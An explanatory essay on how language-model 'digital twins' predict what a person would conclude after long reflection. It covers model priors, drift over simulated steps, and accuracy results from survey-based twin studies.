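# How language models fill the gaps when they predict what a person would conclude on reflection

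## What it means to ask a model for a person's reflective view

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can predict how a particular person would answer a question. Researchers give the model information about the person, ask it the question, and compare its answer with the person's actual answer. They can also ask the model for the person's reflective view, which is what she would conclude after learning the relevant facts and considering the relevant arguments. She has not reached this view and may never reach it, so no document about her contains it, and part of the model's answer has to come from its own training.

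Suppose a woman has given a two-hour interview about her life and answered several hundred survey questions. As far as anyone knows, she has never spent even ten minutes thinking about the moral standing of insects (whether harm to them matters in its own right, and how much). Someone gives a model her interview and survey answers and asks what she would think about the subject after studying it for a month.

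### What her record contains

A person's record is everything about her that goes into the model. The woman is invented, but records like hers exist. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews that an AI voice interviewer held with 1,052 American adults. The team took the script's 99 questions from an existing study of American lives to avoid tailoring them to the later tests. The opening request, for the story of the person's life, gets more than ten minutes. Political views get about five minutes, religion and spirituality get two and a half, and the last question, on what the person values most, gets 80 seconds. The interviewer also improvised about 82 follow-up questions per person, and participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. They then answered 183 questions from the General Social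 Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and a 44-item personality questionnaire.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used only questionnaires, with 500 questions put to 2,058 people. Twenty of the questions measure empathy and six measure "green" values, which might help predict the woman's view of insects. Another 18 measure how much a person enjoys thinking hard, and 15 measure how badly a person wants a question settled. Those last two scales bear on how the woman would spend her month, but are of little help in predicting what she would conclude.

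If her record combines both designs, it covers her upbringing, work, health, debts, party and religion, along with her scores on a few dozen psychological scales. None of the scripted interview questions or survey measures deals with animals, though an improvised follow-up might have touched on a pet or a farm. The record also doesn't show which books she would read during the month, in what order, or whom she would talk to. It has almost nothing on how she changes her mind. The closest is a scripted question about recent changes in her political views, with just under two minutes for the reply.

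Even on ordinary questions, a long interview can leave most of a person's answers neither stated nor implied. Park and colleagues had a model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the transcripts of 200 participants and mark, for each of 150 survey questions, whether the person had stated the answer, implied it, or neither. It judged that participants had stated 10.5% of the answers, and stated or implied 41.4%. For social and moral attitudes, the figures were 1% and 24%. The same model also made the study's predictions, so it may have been generous in marking answers as implied.

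One participant had been on disability for about 17 years, which more or less implies that this person has no supervisor at work. Another claimed to be very liberal on almost everything, and the model treated this as implying a view on the death penalty. The second inference needs a premise, drawn from the model's training, about what very liberal Americans tend to think. An answer about insects would need more premises of this kind, and they would be weaker.

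### Why anyone asks

Much of the interest in simulating people with language models is practical. Toubia and colleagues note that academics would like to pilot experiments on simulated people before paying real ones, and that firms would like to use simulated people to test products and strategies. These users mostly want to know what people think now. The question of what people would conclude on reflection is older and comes from moral philosophy.

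People can want things by mistake, as when someone reaches for a glass of bleach thinking it is water. One natural fix is to equate what is good for her with what she would want if she knew all the facts. But full knowledge also changes what a person needs. In a LessWrong essay, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film and ought to look up the times. Her fully informed counterpart already knows the times and has no wish to look them up. Several philosophers therefore treat the informed self as an adviser, so that what is good for a person is what a better-informed version of her would advise her, as she is now, to pursue. Peter Railton gave a well-known statement of this view in 1986, in which the idealized person reports "what he would want his non-idealized self A to want" (quoted in a 2007 blog post, *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?*). Such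 accounts are called idealized adviser theories, and versions of the idea go back to Henry Sidgwick in 1874.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) made a similar proposal about machines. He suggested that a superintelligent AI should be built to do, roughly, whatever humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wishes then agreed. He begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a clear sense, Fred wants box B. For the individual case, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later encyclopedia entry, lists three directions in which to extrapolate a person: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-knowledge. A month of study would give the woman plenty of the first two and perhaps a little of the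 third.

Both traditions face the possibility that she has no single reflective view to predict. The philosopher David Sobel raised this objection to adviser theories in 1994. As crazy88 and the co-author explain his objection, a person's outlook shifts over time, so there are many informed versions of her, and their advice may conflict. Yudkowsky calls unpredictability in an extrapolation "spread". The woman might reach different conclusions depending on whether she begins her month with experiments on pain in bees or with a philosopher who argues that counting insects leads to absurd conclusions. If so, the correct prediction is a set of probabilities over those conclusions, and it is a mistake for a model to return one confident opinion.

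Connie Rosati, who gave adviser theories their name, also objected in 1995 that the adviser may need feelings the person lacks in order to appreciate every life open to that person. It is then unclear why the person should care what the adviser wants. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, points out that this argument applies only to accounts that demand full information. An account that asks what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing might avoid the objection. The woman is well capable of a month of reading, so her case is modest by the standards of this literature. It is also disputed whether a prediction of her view could carry any authority on her behalf.

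### How a model comes to answer as someone

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, the longest, it processes an enormous quantity of writing, and training adjusts its parameters so that it gives high probability to the word that comes next. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the opening of a letter, for example, it writes more of the letter. Developers then usually turn the base model into an assistant through post-training. They train it on instructions paired with good replies (instruction tuning) and on judgements about which of two replies is better (preference training). Claude Opus 5.5, which Park and colleagues used for their main predictions, is an assistant of this kind.

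A digital twin is a language model given one real person's record and instructed to answer as that person. In the simplest method, the twin is a long prompt. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) prints part of one. The excerpt contains a survey question about which part of the United States the person lives in, the question type, five regions to choose from, and the person's answer, the Midwest. The rest of the record follows in the same format. Park and colleagues put the interview transcript, the survey answers or both into labelled blocks. They instructed the model to answer "exactly as this person would, based only on what you can infer about them" and included as many as four new questions. For each question, the model had to repeat one of the listed options or give a number within the allowed range.

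That last requirement suits a study that has to score every item, but it also means that the model cannot decline to answer. A twin given the woman's record and a five-point scale about insects will produce a number, even if little in her record bears on the question. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wanted his machine to leave a problem pending and call a programmer when the extrapolation became too chaotic.

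The same model simulated all 1,052 of these participants, and only the text it was given changed from one to the next. Without the woman's record, it would still have whatever it learned in training about insects, ethics and how people write about them.

The alternative to prompting is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on human answers. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on some participants' records and their answers to the target questions, then had it predict the answers of participants it had not seen. This teaches the model how records and answers are related in a population. But it requires people who have already answered the target question, and for the insect question that would mean a few hundred people who have finished the month. Other groups fine-tune on large collections of behaviour, hoping the training will carry over to new questions.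 *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that one such model, Centaur, generalizes to new tasks and domains. The paper also grants that no set of inputs captures a person completely, so every twin leaves something out by design.

A model fills the gaps first with the model prior, the answer it leans towards before it uses any information about the person. Researchers can observe this prior through an empty-persona run, in which they ask the question with no record in the prompt. Park and colleagues did this for 200 of their participants. Twins given only five demographic facts matched the empty-persona answers 75% of the time and the real person 61% of the time. Twins given the interview and surveys matched the empty-persona answers 64% of the time and the real person 73% of the time. So a rich record can move a model's answers well away from its prior, at least on the General Social Survey,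 where the record is often relevant to the question. But a person may already hold the view that the model leans towards, so agreement with the empty-persona run doesn't prove that the twin made no use of her record.

The insect prediction would have the same ambiguity, and it would be harder to resolve there. Suppose the twin and the empty-persona run both answer that insects deserve some moral weight. The woman might have come to agree, or her record might have had no effect on the answer. The prior on this question could also be skewed for reasons unrelated to her. People who study insect minds for a month and come away unmoved presumably write fewer essays about it than people who come away worried, and a base model learns from the essays. Post-training may then shift the answer again.

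### How far the question lies from the record

Predictions rely more on the prior as counterfactual distance grows. This distance is how far a question or situation is from anything the record covers. Yudkowsky used "distance" for a related quantity, how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is today. She would readily accept a short-distance wish once she heard the explanation, but a long-distance one would be incomprehensible to her. The two measures can differ. Her favourite pizza topping has no distance in Yudkowsky's sense, but it may be far from anything in her record if the interviewer never asked about food.

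The share of answers stated or implied in Park and colleagues' interview transcripts gives a rough idea of counterfactual distance, which has no unit of measurement. The interviews gave a basis for 70% of answers about facts and behaviour, 24% of answers on social and moral attitudes, and 5.5% of choices in five economic games, such as how to split $5 with another participant.

The situations that matter here form a ladder, from the nearest to the farthest:

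1. A familiar survey question. The woman has told a surveyor what she thinks of the death penalty, and the researchers keep that answer from the model.
2. A question in a new study. She plays a game for money, or judges a story about a careless nurse, and her record contains nothing similar.
3. A view after reading something new, say one article on whether bees feel pain.
4. A view after deliberation. She spends a weekend discussing insects with a dozen strangers, one of whom farms crickets.
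5. A view after long reflection, which is where the month of study belongs. Coherent extrapolated volition lies further up still.

The big change comes between the second step and the third. On the first two, the model only has to work out what the person who left the record already thinks or would do. From the third step on, she has changed slightly, and the model also has to predict how. It might get that wrong even with a perfect account of her present opinions.

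Researchers have tested predictions directly against a person's own answers only on the lower rungs. The evidence for the higher rungs is less direct, and for long reflection there is no set of real answers to check against. The insect case is testable in principle. A team could collect the woman's record, write down the twin's prediction, pay her to study for a month, and then ask her what she thinks. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys, so paying a few hundred people to study for a month would cost far more. The experiment would also show only one conclusion per participant, though she might have reached a different one if her month of study had gone differently.

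## Why the model's own tendencies take over where the record ends

To predict what the woman would think about insects after a month of study, a model has to fill in what she reads, which points get the emphasis, how she reacts to them, and when she stops, all of which affect the answer. Her record contains little about any of this, so the model has to draw most of it from its training.

### What the model adds to the record

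The choice and order of readings can by themselves affect the conclusion a model predicts. *Ask WhAI* (2025) describes language models playing medical specialists who work through a shared patient file. Early notes in the file strongly influenced their later reasoning, even when later evidence contradicted the notes, and hiding the notes weakened the effect. Later specialists also interpreted the same data differently depending on whether the early visits were with sceptical neurologists or more open rheumatologists. A model that simulates the woman's month likewise has to choose what comes first. If it starts with an experiment on pain in bees, that choice biases the result before her character has any influence.

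Suppose she does read about the bees. Some readers would find the experiment troubling, and others would put the bees' behaviour down to reflex. Her empathy score gives some hint of how she would react, though it presumably reflects how she responds to people more than to bees. Small things could matter too. A comment under Oleg Trott's LessWrong post *Alignment* recalls an old worry, from a commenter called Marcello, that a person's mood when she hears an argument could affect whether she comes to trust it.

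Trott's post proposes giving a chatbot the goal of doing what a chosen person, "having considered this carefully for a while", would have wanted. "For a while" leaves the stopping point open, and the commenters disagree about how much that matters. One guesses that the result would be fairly stable for someone twice as smart who thinks for ten times as long with ten times the information, but doubts that it would settle as those resources grow without limit. This commenter suggests stopping at a moderate point. Another expects that whoever exists at the stopping point could go on to develop almost any new set of values. The insect question has a deadline, but a simulation can still have the woman reach a firm view in the first week and defend it for the rest of the month, or leave her wavering on the last day.

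### How a thin record pulls people together

A simple formula shows why the model's share grows as the record becomes less relevant. It is an illustration, with invented numbers. Say that people finish their month and rate how much insects matter on a scale from 0 to 100. Then:

Real answer = μ + ρσz + noise

Simulated answer = m + ρσz

- μ is the average answer that people would give, and σ is the human spread (the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical person is from the average).
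- z is the lean of one person's record, in standard units. A value of +1.5 means that the record points well towards concern for insects.
- ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how informative the record is about this question. It is the correlation between the lean of people's records and their real answers.
- m is the model prior.
- The noise is whatever the record cannot predict. Its standard deviation is σ√(1 − ρ²), so it grows as ρ falls.

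These equations are generous to the model. They assume that it reads the lean of the record correctly and gives it exactly the right weight, so the only mistake is to start from m instead of μ. Take μ = 50, m = 62 and σ = 20, and two people whose records lean equally far in opposite directions:

| | Record leans +1.5 | Record leans −1.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.7, real answers on average | 71 | 29 | 42 |
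| ρ = 0.7, simulated | 83 | 41 | 42 |
| ρ = 0.1, real answers on average | 53 | 47 | 6 |
| ρ = 0.1, simulated | 65 | 59 | 6 |

The simulated pair disagree sharply when the record is informative, but an uninformative record moves each of them only three points from 62, the answer the model would have given with no record.

The real people in the bottom half of the table still disagree. The figures 53 and 47 are averages over everyone with such a record, and individual answers scatter around them with a standard deviation of almost 20. If the scatter follows a bell curve, two real people, one with each record, would typically be about 23 points apart, and about two times in five the one whose record leans against insects would give the higher answer. The simulation leaves out this scatter, which is one reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from agreement among simulated people.

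A twin is worth having if it is more accurate than a person-blind baseline, which predicts the same value for everyone (here, the human average of 50). With the same numbers as before, the baseline's typical error (the root mean square) is 20 points. The twin's is about 19 when ρ = 0.7 and about 23 when ρ = 0.1. In general, the twin is more accurate than the baseline only if ρσ is larger than the gap between m and μ, which here means a ρ above 0.6.

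*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes twins in similar terms. The underlying model supplies a prior distribution of answers, and the person's record updates it. In one example, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. If their twins answer 3 and 5, the difference between the twins is right, but each answer is one point too high. The 12-point gap in the illustration is 0.6 of a standard deviation. Across the paper's studies, the average answers of twins and humans differed by about 0.35 of a standard deviation, so the illustration is somewhat pessimistic, at least for views that people already hold. The paper also argues that twins stay too close to the underlying model, which would mean that real twins give the record less weight than the formula does.

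How high ρ is for the insect question depends on how much a person's survey answers reveal about her deviation on it, meaning the difference between her answer and the average human answer. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) divides such deviations into parts. Part of a deviation is general: she may give higher ratings than most people, and do so again when researchers ask a second time. Another part is the person-by-item signal, which is stable but specific to one question. For example, she might be stern about most moral matters but unusually soft about spiders. Several hundred survey answers are a good guide to the general part, but they reveal the specific part only if some of them bear on insects or on something that goes with views about insects. Few or none of hers do.

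### Many steps of simulated reflection

So far the model has jumped to the end of the month. It could instead simulate the month step by step. At each step, the woman would read something, the model would write down what she now thinks, and the next step would start from there. This looks more faithful to reflection, but the model prior can influence the prediction at every step.

Suppose each step keeps 80% of her deviation from m. After n steps, 0.8ⁿ of it remains. If she begins at 92, which is 30 points above the model's 62, she is at 86 after one step, about 72 after five and about 65 after ten, when about 11% of her deviation is left. Someone who begins at 32 ends up at about 59 after ten steps. The 80% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If each step kept 95%, about 60% of the deviation would remain after ten. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent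 LLM Deliberation*, fitted an equation of this kind to models discussing medical diagnoses and found a pull of about a third of the remaining distance per round. However, the hidden anchor clearly helped to predict new runs for only one of their three models.

Psychologists use chains of guesses, a method called iterated learning, to find out what people assume before they see any evidence. The theorem behind the general pattern is that if every link in such a chain is a Bayesian inference from the same prior, the starting point eventually stops mattering and the chain produces samples from the prior. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied the method to GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. In one task, they gave the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted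 lifespan, and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task. Lifespan predictions settled into a stable distribution after about 2 rounds, judgements about causes after 7 or 8, and predictions of film takings after 11. By then, the starting point no longer affected the answers.

The comparison with simulated reflection is imperfect. Zhu and Griffiths passed on very little from one round to the next, often a single number. A simulated month would lose less per step if each step began from a full page about the woman's current thinking. The theorem also assumes that each answer is a random draw from the possibilities the evidence leaves open. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) distinguishes such random draws from deterministic decisions, and the theorem does not cover a model that always returns its single best guess. Where the theorem applies, the chain ends in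 a spread of answers, so two simulations of the same woman could finish in different places for reasons unrelated to her.

One remedy is to put her whole record back in the prompt at every step, so that the simulation drifts towards the answer the record supports and away from m. But if ρ is 0.1, this hardly changes the answer, which is 65 for someone whose record leans +1.5.

Instructions can also lose influence while they are still in the prompt. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, through dialogues of more than 100 rounds. They gave the models personality questionnaires at intervals. The answers became less like the character's and more like those the same model gave with no character to play. This shift was stronger in dialogues made up of practical requests, such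 as planning a trip to Lyon, than in interviews about the character's life. The character description was still available throughout, because even the longest dialogues fitted comfortably within the amount of text the models could process. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports earlier findings of drift within eight rounds and one proposed cause, that the opening instructions have less influence as the conversation gets longer. These characters are famous, and the models had presumably read a lot about them in training, whereas a model has only the record to go on for the woman.

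Long conversations also end in different places for different models. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a point in a mathematical space where similar texts lie close together. The conversations started in a shared region and then separated, with each model settling into its own region. This happened both when the copies argued opposite sides and when they were neutral discussants. The space captures style and wording as well as content, so the result doesn't prove that each model tends towards particular opinions, but it does suggest that the choice of model would affect where a simulated month of reflection ends up.

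The illustration also treats m as fixed, which may be wrong. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of a model, Qwen 3 32B, over conversations of up to 15 turns with another model playing the user. Qwen stayed close to its usual assistant character when the subject was coding or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. The philosophical ones were about AI capabilities and self-awareness, and a conversation about insects might not have the same effect. If it did, m would change while the woman's simulated views drifted towards it.

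### Is leaning on the average a mistake?

When there is little evidence about one case, leaning on what is typical of similar cases is good statistical practice because it makes errors smaller on average. *LLM-Prior* (2025) gives an example with a coin. A language model supplied a prior centred on a fair coin, the data showed 80% heads, and the combined estimate was 66.7%. These figures correspond to eight heads in ten flips, which could easily be luck, so an estimate between 50% and 80% is sensible.

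But the prior's centre has to be about right. In another of the paper's cases, the model supplied a strong prior with an average of 90% heads. Combined with the same ten flips, that prior would give an estimate of about 89%. If the coin is fair, that estimate is worse than the one from the flips alone. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) compared such priors with standard shrinkage methods in regression problems with small samples. On real data from California, a method that sets its shrinkage from the data (empirical Bayes) had a lower average error than a prior taken from a language model. This is only one dataset, and it concerns regression coefficients rather than opinions, but it shows that a language model's guess is not always a good value to shrink towards.

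If m were equal to μ, the twins with thin records would answer 53 and 47, and nobody could do better with the same information. The remaining problem would be the wording, because a user who reads "she would give insects 53 out of 100" will probably take it as a finding about her, although 50 of the 53 points are the same for everybody. Peng and colleagues warn of decisions based on "an illusion of personalization".

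Model output can serve as a prior without this pretence. In *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026), a language model supplies likely answers for a fixed set of invented personas. For each real user, the system starts with a probability for each persona, chooses questions to ask her, and updates the probabilities after each reply. Before her first reply, its output is based only on the prior and is presented that way. A twin's prompt contains no such prior, and the twin answers in the same confident first person throughout.

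For an ordinary survey question, researchers can measure the gap between m and μ. If they ask a few hundred people and find an average of 50 where the twins average 62, they can subtract 12 points from every twin's answer. They can't do this for a reflective view, because nobody has collected the answers that would give μ. Today's average answer is no substitute. If people now average 50 and the twins average 62, the extra 12 points may be the model's bias or the effect a month of study would have on people, and the simulated answers would be the same in either case.

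Simulating more people doesn't help, because every twin shares the error. A thousand twins would estimate 62 very precisely.

Laudy (2026), in *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, describes the same difficulty in terms of experiments. A person either gets a treatment or doesn't, so researchers can compare a twin with her only under the condition she experienced. To trust the twin under the other condition, they have to assume that its accuracy carries over, apart from some extra error that Laudy calls the extrapolation penalty. He expects the penalty to be small when the two conditions are alike, such as two doses of one drug, and possibly large when the treatment is unlike anything the simulator has been exposed to. He writes that the assumption "can fail silently", and that errors may compound over many periods even if the simulator is well calibrated at each one. A twin that does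 well on the woman's present opinions has therefore been tested only under a condition very different from a month of study.

### The worry that the model predicts a fabrication

All of this assumes that the model is at least estimating the woman's view, which some critics doubt. A commenter on Trott's post points out that a base model outputs whatever text would be likely to follow the prompt on the internet. Given the heading "Notes From a Prompt Factory", a good predictor will continue with fiction, because text under that heading on today's internet is fiction. The same goes for blueprints of a fusion power plant. Nobody knows how to build one that works, so any blueprint online is invented or wrong, and a more capable predictor would only be better at recognizing that. The model is more likely to produce a real proof that there are infinitely many primes, because the internet has plenty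 of them. Another commenter concludes that a model asked for something that exists only in made-up form will predict what the made-up version looks like.

As with the fusion plant, there is no real text of this kind about the woman's conclusions after a month. An invented account could be entirely convincing, but it would probably be neater than her actual month, with a conclusion that follows from the reading and suits the character in the record.

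This argument applies most directly to base models, since an assistant is no longer just continuing a web page. However, the people or models that judge replies in post-training can't check a claim about what someone would conclude on reflection any better than the assistant can. They can reward answers that sound like the person, but those include good fabrications.

One reply in the thread is that language models absorb the explicit and tacit knowledge of millions of authors, and that better models would absorb more. The critic agrees but denies that this helps, since the model would use the knowledge to predict the fiction. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller answer, treating a language model as a predictor that infers hidden states of the world from its prompt and uses them to predict further text. If the prompt describes a researcher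 starting a project and asks for the outcome a year later, the model has to predict what happens to the researcher in between. Similarly, the woman's interview is evidence about her dispositions. The way she describes a divorce or a lost job might reveal how she deals with unwelcome facts, and a good enough model could use that to predict her response to the bees.

How well a model predicts a person depends on how much it knows about them. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that learns that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. If it knows little about him, it may rely on the model prior and infer a stock motive, such as wanting to go home to his family. That is a reasonable guess about people in general, but it is wrong about him because he grew up in the Bay Area. If the model knows a lot about him, it may infer that there has been an earthquake.

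They also point out that putting text in a prompt doesn't make it true. A line saying that the woman has studied insects for a month is evidence for every situation in which someone would write that line, including writing a story. So the worry about fabrication remains even on their account, though a long and obviously genuine record should make the fictional readings less likely.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, are more optimistic about inference from small clues. They compare the model to an experienced detective who can work out a suspect's habits and psychology from age, gender and occupation. In their experiments, more detailed profiles made simulated personalities more stable and easier to tell apart. But in one of their designs, the model wrote the details from an outline based on census data. Invented details can make simulated people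 easier to tell apart without making them accurate, because two invented life stories will differ even if the two real people are alike.

A model that is better at inferring dispositions has a higher ρ, and one with more information about how people change their minds may also have an m closer to μ. But the information in the record limits how high ρ can go. If a friend lends her a book in the second week and it changes her mind, that change remains part of the noise, because nothing recorded beforehand could have revealed it.

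## Tests on held-out answers to familiar surveys

The easiest way to measure how much a model learns from a person's record is to withhold some of the person's answers and score the model's predictions of them. A score of, say, 70% is hard to interpret without a comparison. People don't always give the same answer twice, so researchers ask them again, often about two weeks later, and measure retest agreement. Many questions also have one popular answer, and the usual person-blind baseline for multiple-choice questions is to predict that answer for everybody.

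A good predictor can exceed retest agreement, so retest agreement is not a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose a person answers yes to a question nine times out of ten and no otherwise, more or less at random. Two of her answers will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time. A twin that reaches retest agreement may therefore still have missed something stable about her.

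### The General Social Survey

The study by Park and colleagues includes both comparisons. After the interview, the surveys and the personality questionnaire, participants played five economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. The final sample consists of the 1,052 people who returned about two weeks later and repeated everything except the interview.

Some survey questions were nearly the same as questions in the interview script, so a model with the transcript could copy the participant's reply. For example, both asked whether the participant's mother had worked for pay for at least a year while the participant was growing up. The team had another model, GPT-4.1, compare all 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions, and people checked the pairs it flagged. The team then dropped 27 of the 177 multiple-choice questions and scored the remaining 150. Twins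 given the interview scored 69.4% on the reduced set and would have scored 72.4% on the full one. The screening removed only duplicate questions, so a transcript can still contain the answer to a remaining survey question if the participant mentioned it in reply to something else.

The last column below shows how far each method gets from the person-blind baseline (0%) to retest agreement (100%).

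| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | below 0% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| The person's short self-description | 59.7% | 2% |
| Five demographic facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

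Telling the model a person's age, gender, race, party and ideology made it about one percentage point more accurate than giving everyone the same answer. That baseline has an advantage, because it uses the sample's own most common answers, which nobody knows before asking. A baseline that instead uses the most common answers from the public 2022 survey was right 56.3% of the time on the 132 questions that allow the comparison. With either baseline, the large improvement comes from the interview and the survey answers.

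Much of the interview was unnecessary. When the team deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. With bullet-point summaries, which removed the person's own way of speaking, accuracy was 68.7%.

Some of the combined twins' accuracy may also depend on when people answered. The twins' survey records came from the same wave as the held-out answers. When the combined twins are scored against answers from the second wave, a fortnight later, their accuracy drops from 72.8% to 70.7%, while the demographic twins stay at about 60%. So up to about two points may reflect a temporary mood or way of using the answer scales.

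Ordinary machine learning did about as well as the combined twins. Decision trees reached 72.6% using each person's demographics and other survey answers, but they had to learn from about 840 other people's answers to every target question, which a prompted twin doesn't need. With answers from only 200 people, they reached 69.8%, close to the interview twins. The smaller language model that Park and colleagues fine-tuned on interviews, surveys and other participants' answers did best, at 75.2%. When they fine-tuned it on demographics alone, it reached 62.2%.

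The team had not preregistered the survey twins, the combined twins or the fine-tuned models. Three of its members later co-founded a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, though the study's design, data collection and first analyses came before that.

### Where the 85% comes from

In the 2024 version of the paper, twins using an older model, GPT-4o, reproduced survey answers 85% as accurately as participants reproduced their own. Toubia and colleagues, for example, cite this finding. The 85% is the twin's accuracy divided by the person's retest agreement, though people often describe it as the twin's accuracy.

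In the current version of the paper, GPT-4o with the interviews gets 65.6% of the 150 questions right. Dividing that by the retest agreement of 79.5% gives about 83%, but predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone would score 75% on the same scale. The GPT-4o twins cover only 31% of the distance from that person-blind baseline to retest agreement. This is easier to see in the current version because its main text gives raw accuracy beside retest agreement. The newer model's combined twins would have a ratio of about 92%.

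### Personality and money

For personality, Park and colleagues hid all the answers on the trait they wanted to predict. Scores on the five traits run from 1 to 5. The typical error was 0.65 for the demographic twins, the same as for predicting the sample average for everybody. It fell to 0.47 for the combined twins, so the model got information about personality from the record. When people retook the test themselves, the typical error was 0.30.

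The paper's main correlations for personality make the twins look better, at 0.73 for the demographic twins and 0.86 for the combined twins, compared with 0.95 for the retest. These correlations compare the pattern of each person's five scores with the pattern of their twin's scores. Most people presumably have somewhat similar patterns, which would explain how the demographic twins reach 0.73 even though their errors are no smaller than those from guessing the average. When the team instead measured how well the interview twins predicted who scores higher than whom on a trait, the correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the retest.

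In the economic games, the record didn't help. Participants decided, for example, how much of $4 to put into a pot that the researchers would double and share equally among four players. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The demographic twins' error was 0.27, the combined twins' was 0.29, and the retest's was 0.21. Within each game, the combined twins' choices had an average correlation of only 0.11 with those of the people they represented.

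The twins' choices were too close to the ones that earn the most money, and the richer records did not change this. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. That seems plausible. The woman might conclude that insects matter and keep buying the same food, and these results give little reason to trust a twin's prediction of what she would buy.

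### Distortions in the group as a whole

Predictions can be fairly accurate for individuals and still misrepresent the group. Park and colleagues took eight such distortions from earlier research, measured them in the demographic twins, and checked how much the combined records reduced each gap between the twins and people.

| Measure | Demographic twins | Combined twins | People | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
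| Error in average answers (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Spread of answers, relative to people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distance between answer distributions (steps on the answer scale) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Average correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Share of variation along a single dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Average correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
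| Size of experimental effects, relative to people | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Closeness to the money-maximizing choice | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The median is 53.5%. Fine-tuning on the rich records raised it to 69.3%, but did nothing for the last row.

The narrower spread is partly expected, because best guesses leave out the scatter in real answers. The correlation with ideology is more worrying for a question like the one about insects. Politics predicts even the combined twins' other attitudes more strongly than it predicts those of real people, for whom the link is weak. If the woman is very liberal, a twin will probably give her the view of insects associated with being very liberal, more consistently than actual liberals hold it.

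Richer records did at least reduce the influence of the stereotype. Twins built from a short self-description matched the demographic twin 15.6 percentage points more often than they matched the person. The combined twins matched the person 3.6 points more often than they matched the demographic twin.

The exaggerated experimental effects matter for predicting reflection because they concern reactions to new information. In one experiment, participants read about a nursing-home employee who had switched patients' medications, either on purpose or by mistake. Those who read that it was deliberate were more likely to choose tasks about blame and punishment. The effect was 0.41 standard deviations in people and 0.81 in the combined twins. In the median experiment, the twins' effect was 4.9 times too large. The twins' narrower spread explains a little over a third of this inflation, and the rest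 comes from larger differences between the conditions. Five experiments are too few to establish a rule, but twins may also exaggerate people's reactions to other new information, such as an article.

### Twin-2K-500

Toubia and colleagues built their dataset, Twin-2K-500, so that anyone could test twins against real people. In early 2025 they asked an online panel their 500 questions in three weekly waves. A fourth wave, two weeks after the third, repeated 88 of the questions to measure retest agreement. The 2,058 people who finished all four waves spent about 2.4 hours on them in total. Peng and colleagues later ran new studies with the same panel.

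The 88 questions were also the held-out ones. They made up 16 classic experiments on biases in judgement and one study in which people said whether they would buy each of 40 products at a given price. This is a harder test than predicting one survey answer from many similar ones, because the record contains personality scales, ability tests and economic choices but none of the bias experiments.

The twins, built with GPT-4.1-mini, scored 71.7% against a retest agreement of 81.7%, a ratio the paper gives as just under 88%. Random guessing scored 59.2%, or 72% as a ratio. Its score is high because near misses get partial credit. For example, a prediction of 4 on a five-point scale scores 75% if the person answered 5. The twins scored a little over halfway between random guessing and retest agreement. Random guessing is also a lower baseline than the average human answer, so some of the twins'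 improvement over it may not depend on information about the individuals. Accuracy stayed between about 68% and 72% across more than a dozen variations in the model, the prompt and the format of the record.

The individual tasks show where the model's own knowledge and opinions affected the twins' answers. In one, participants estimated how many African countries belong to the United Nations after being shown a high or a low number, to test whether it would bias their estimates. About 10% of people gave the correct answer, 54, compared with 98.8% of the twins. In another, participants considered a vaccine with a 5% risk of death that would protect them from a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of people refused it, but only 4% of twins did. About 45% of people supported deporting more of those who are in the country illegally, compared with 26% of twins.

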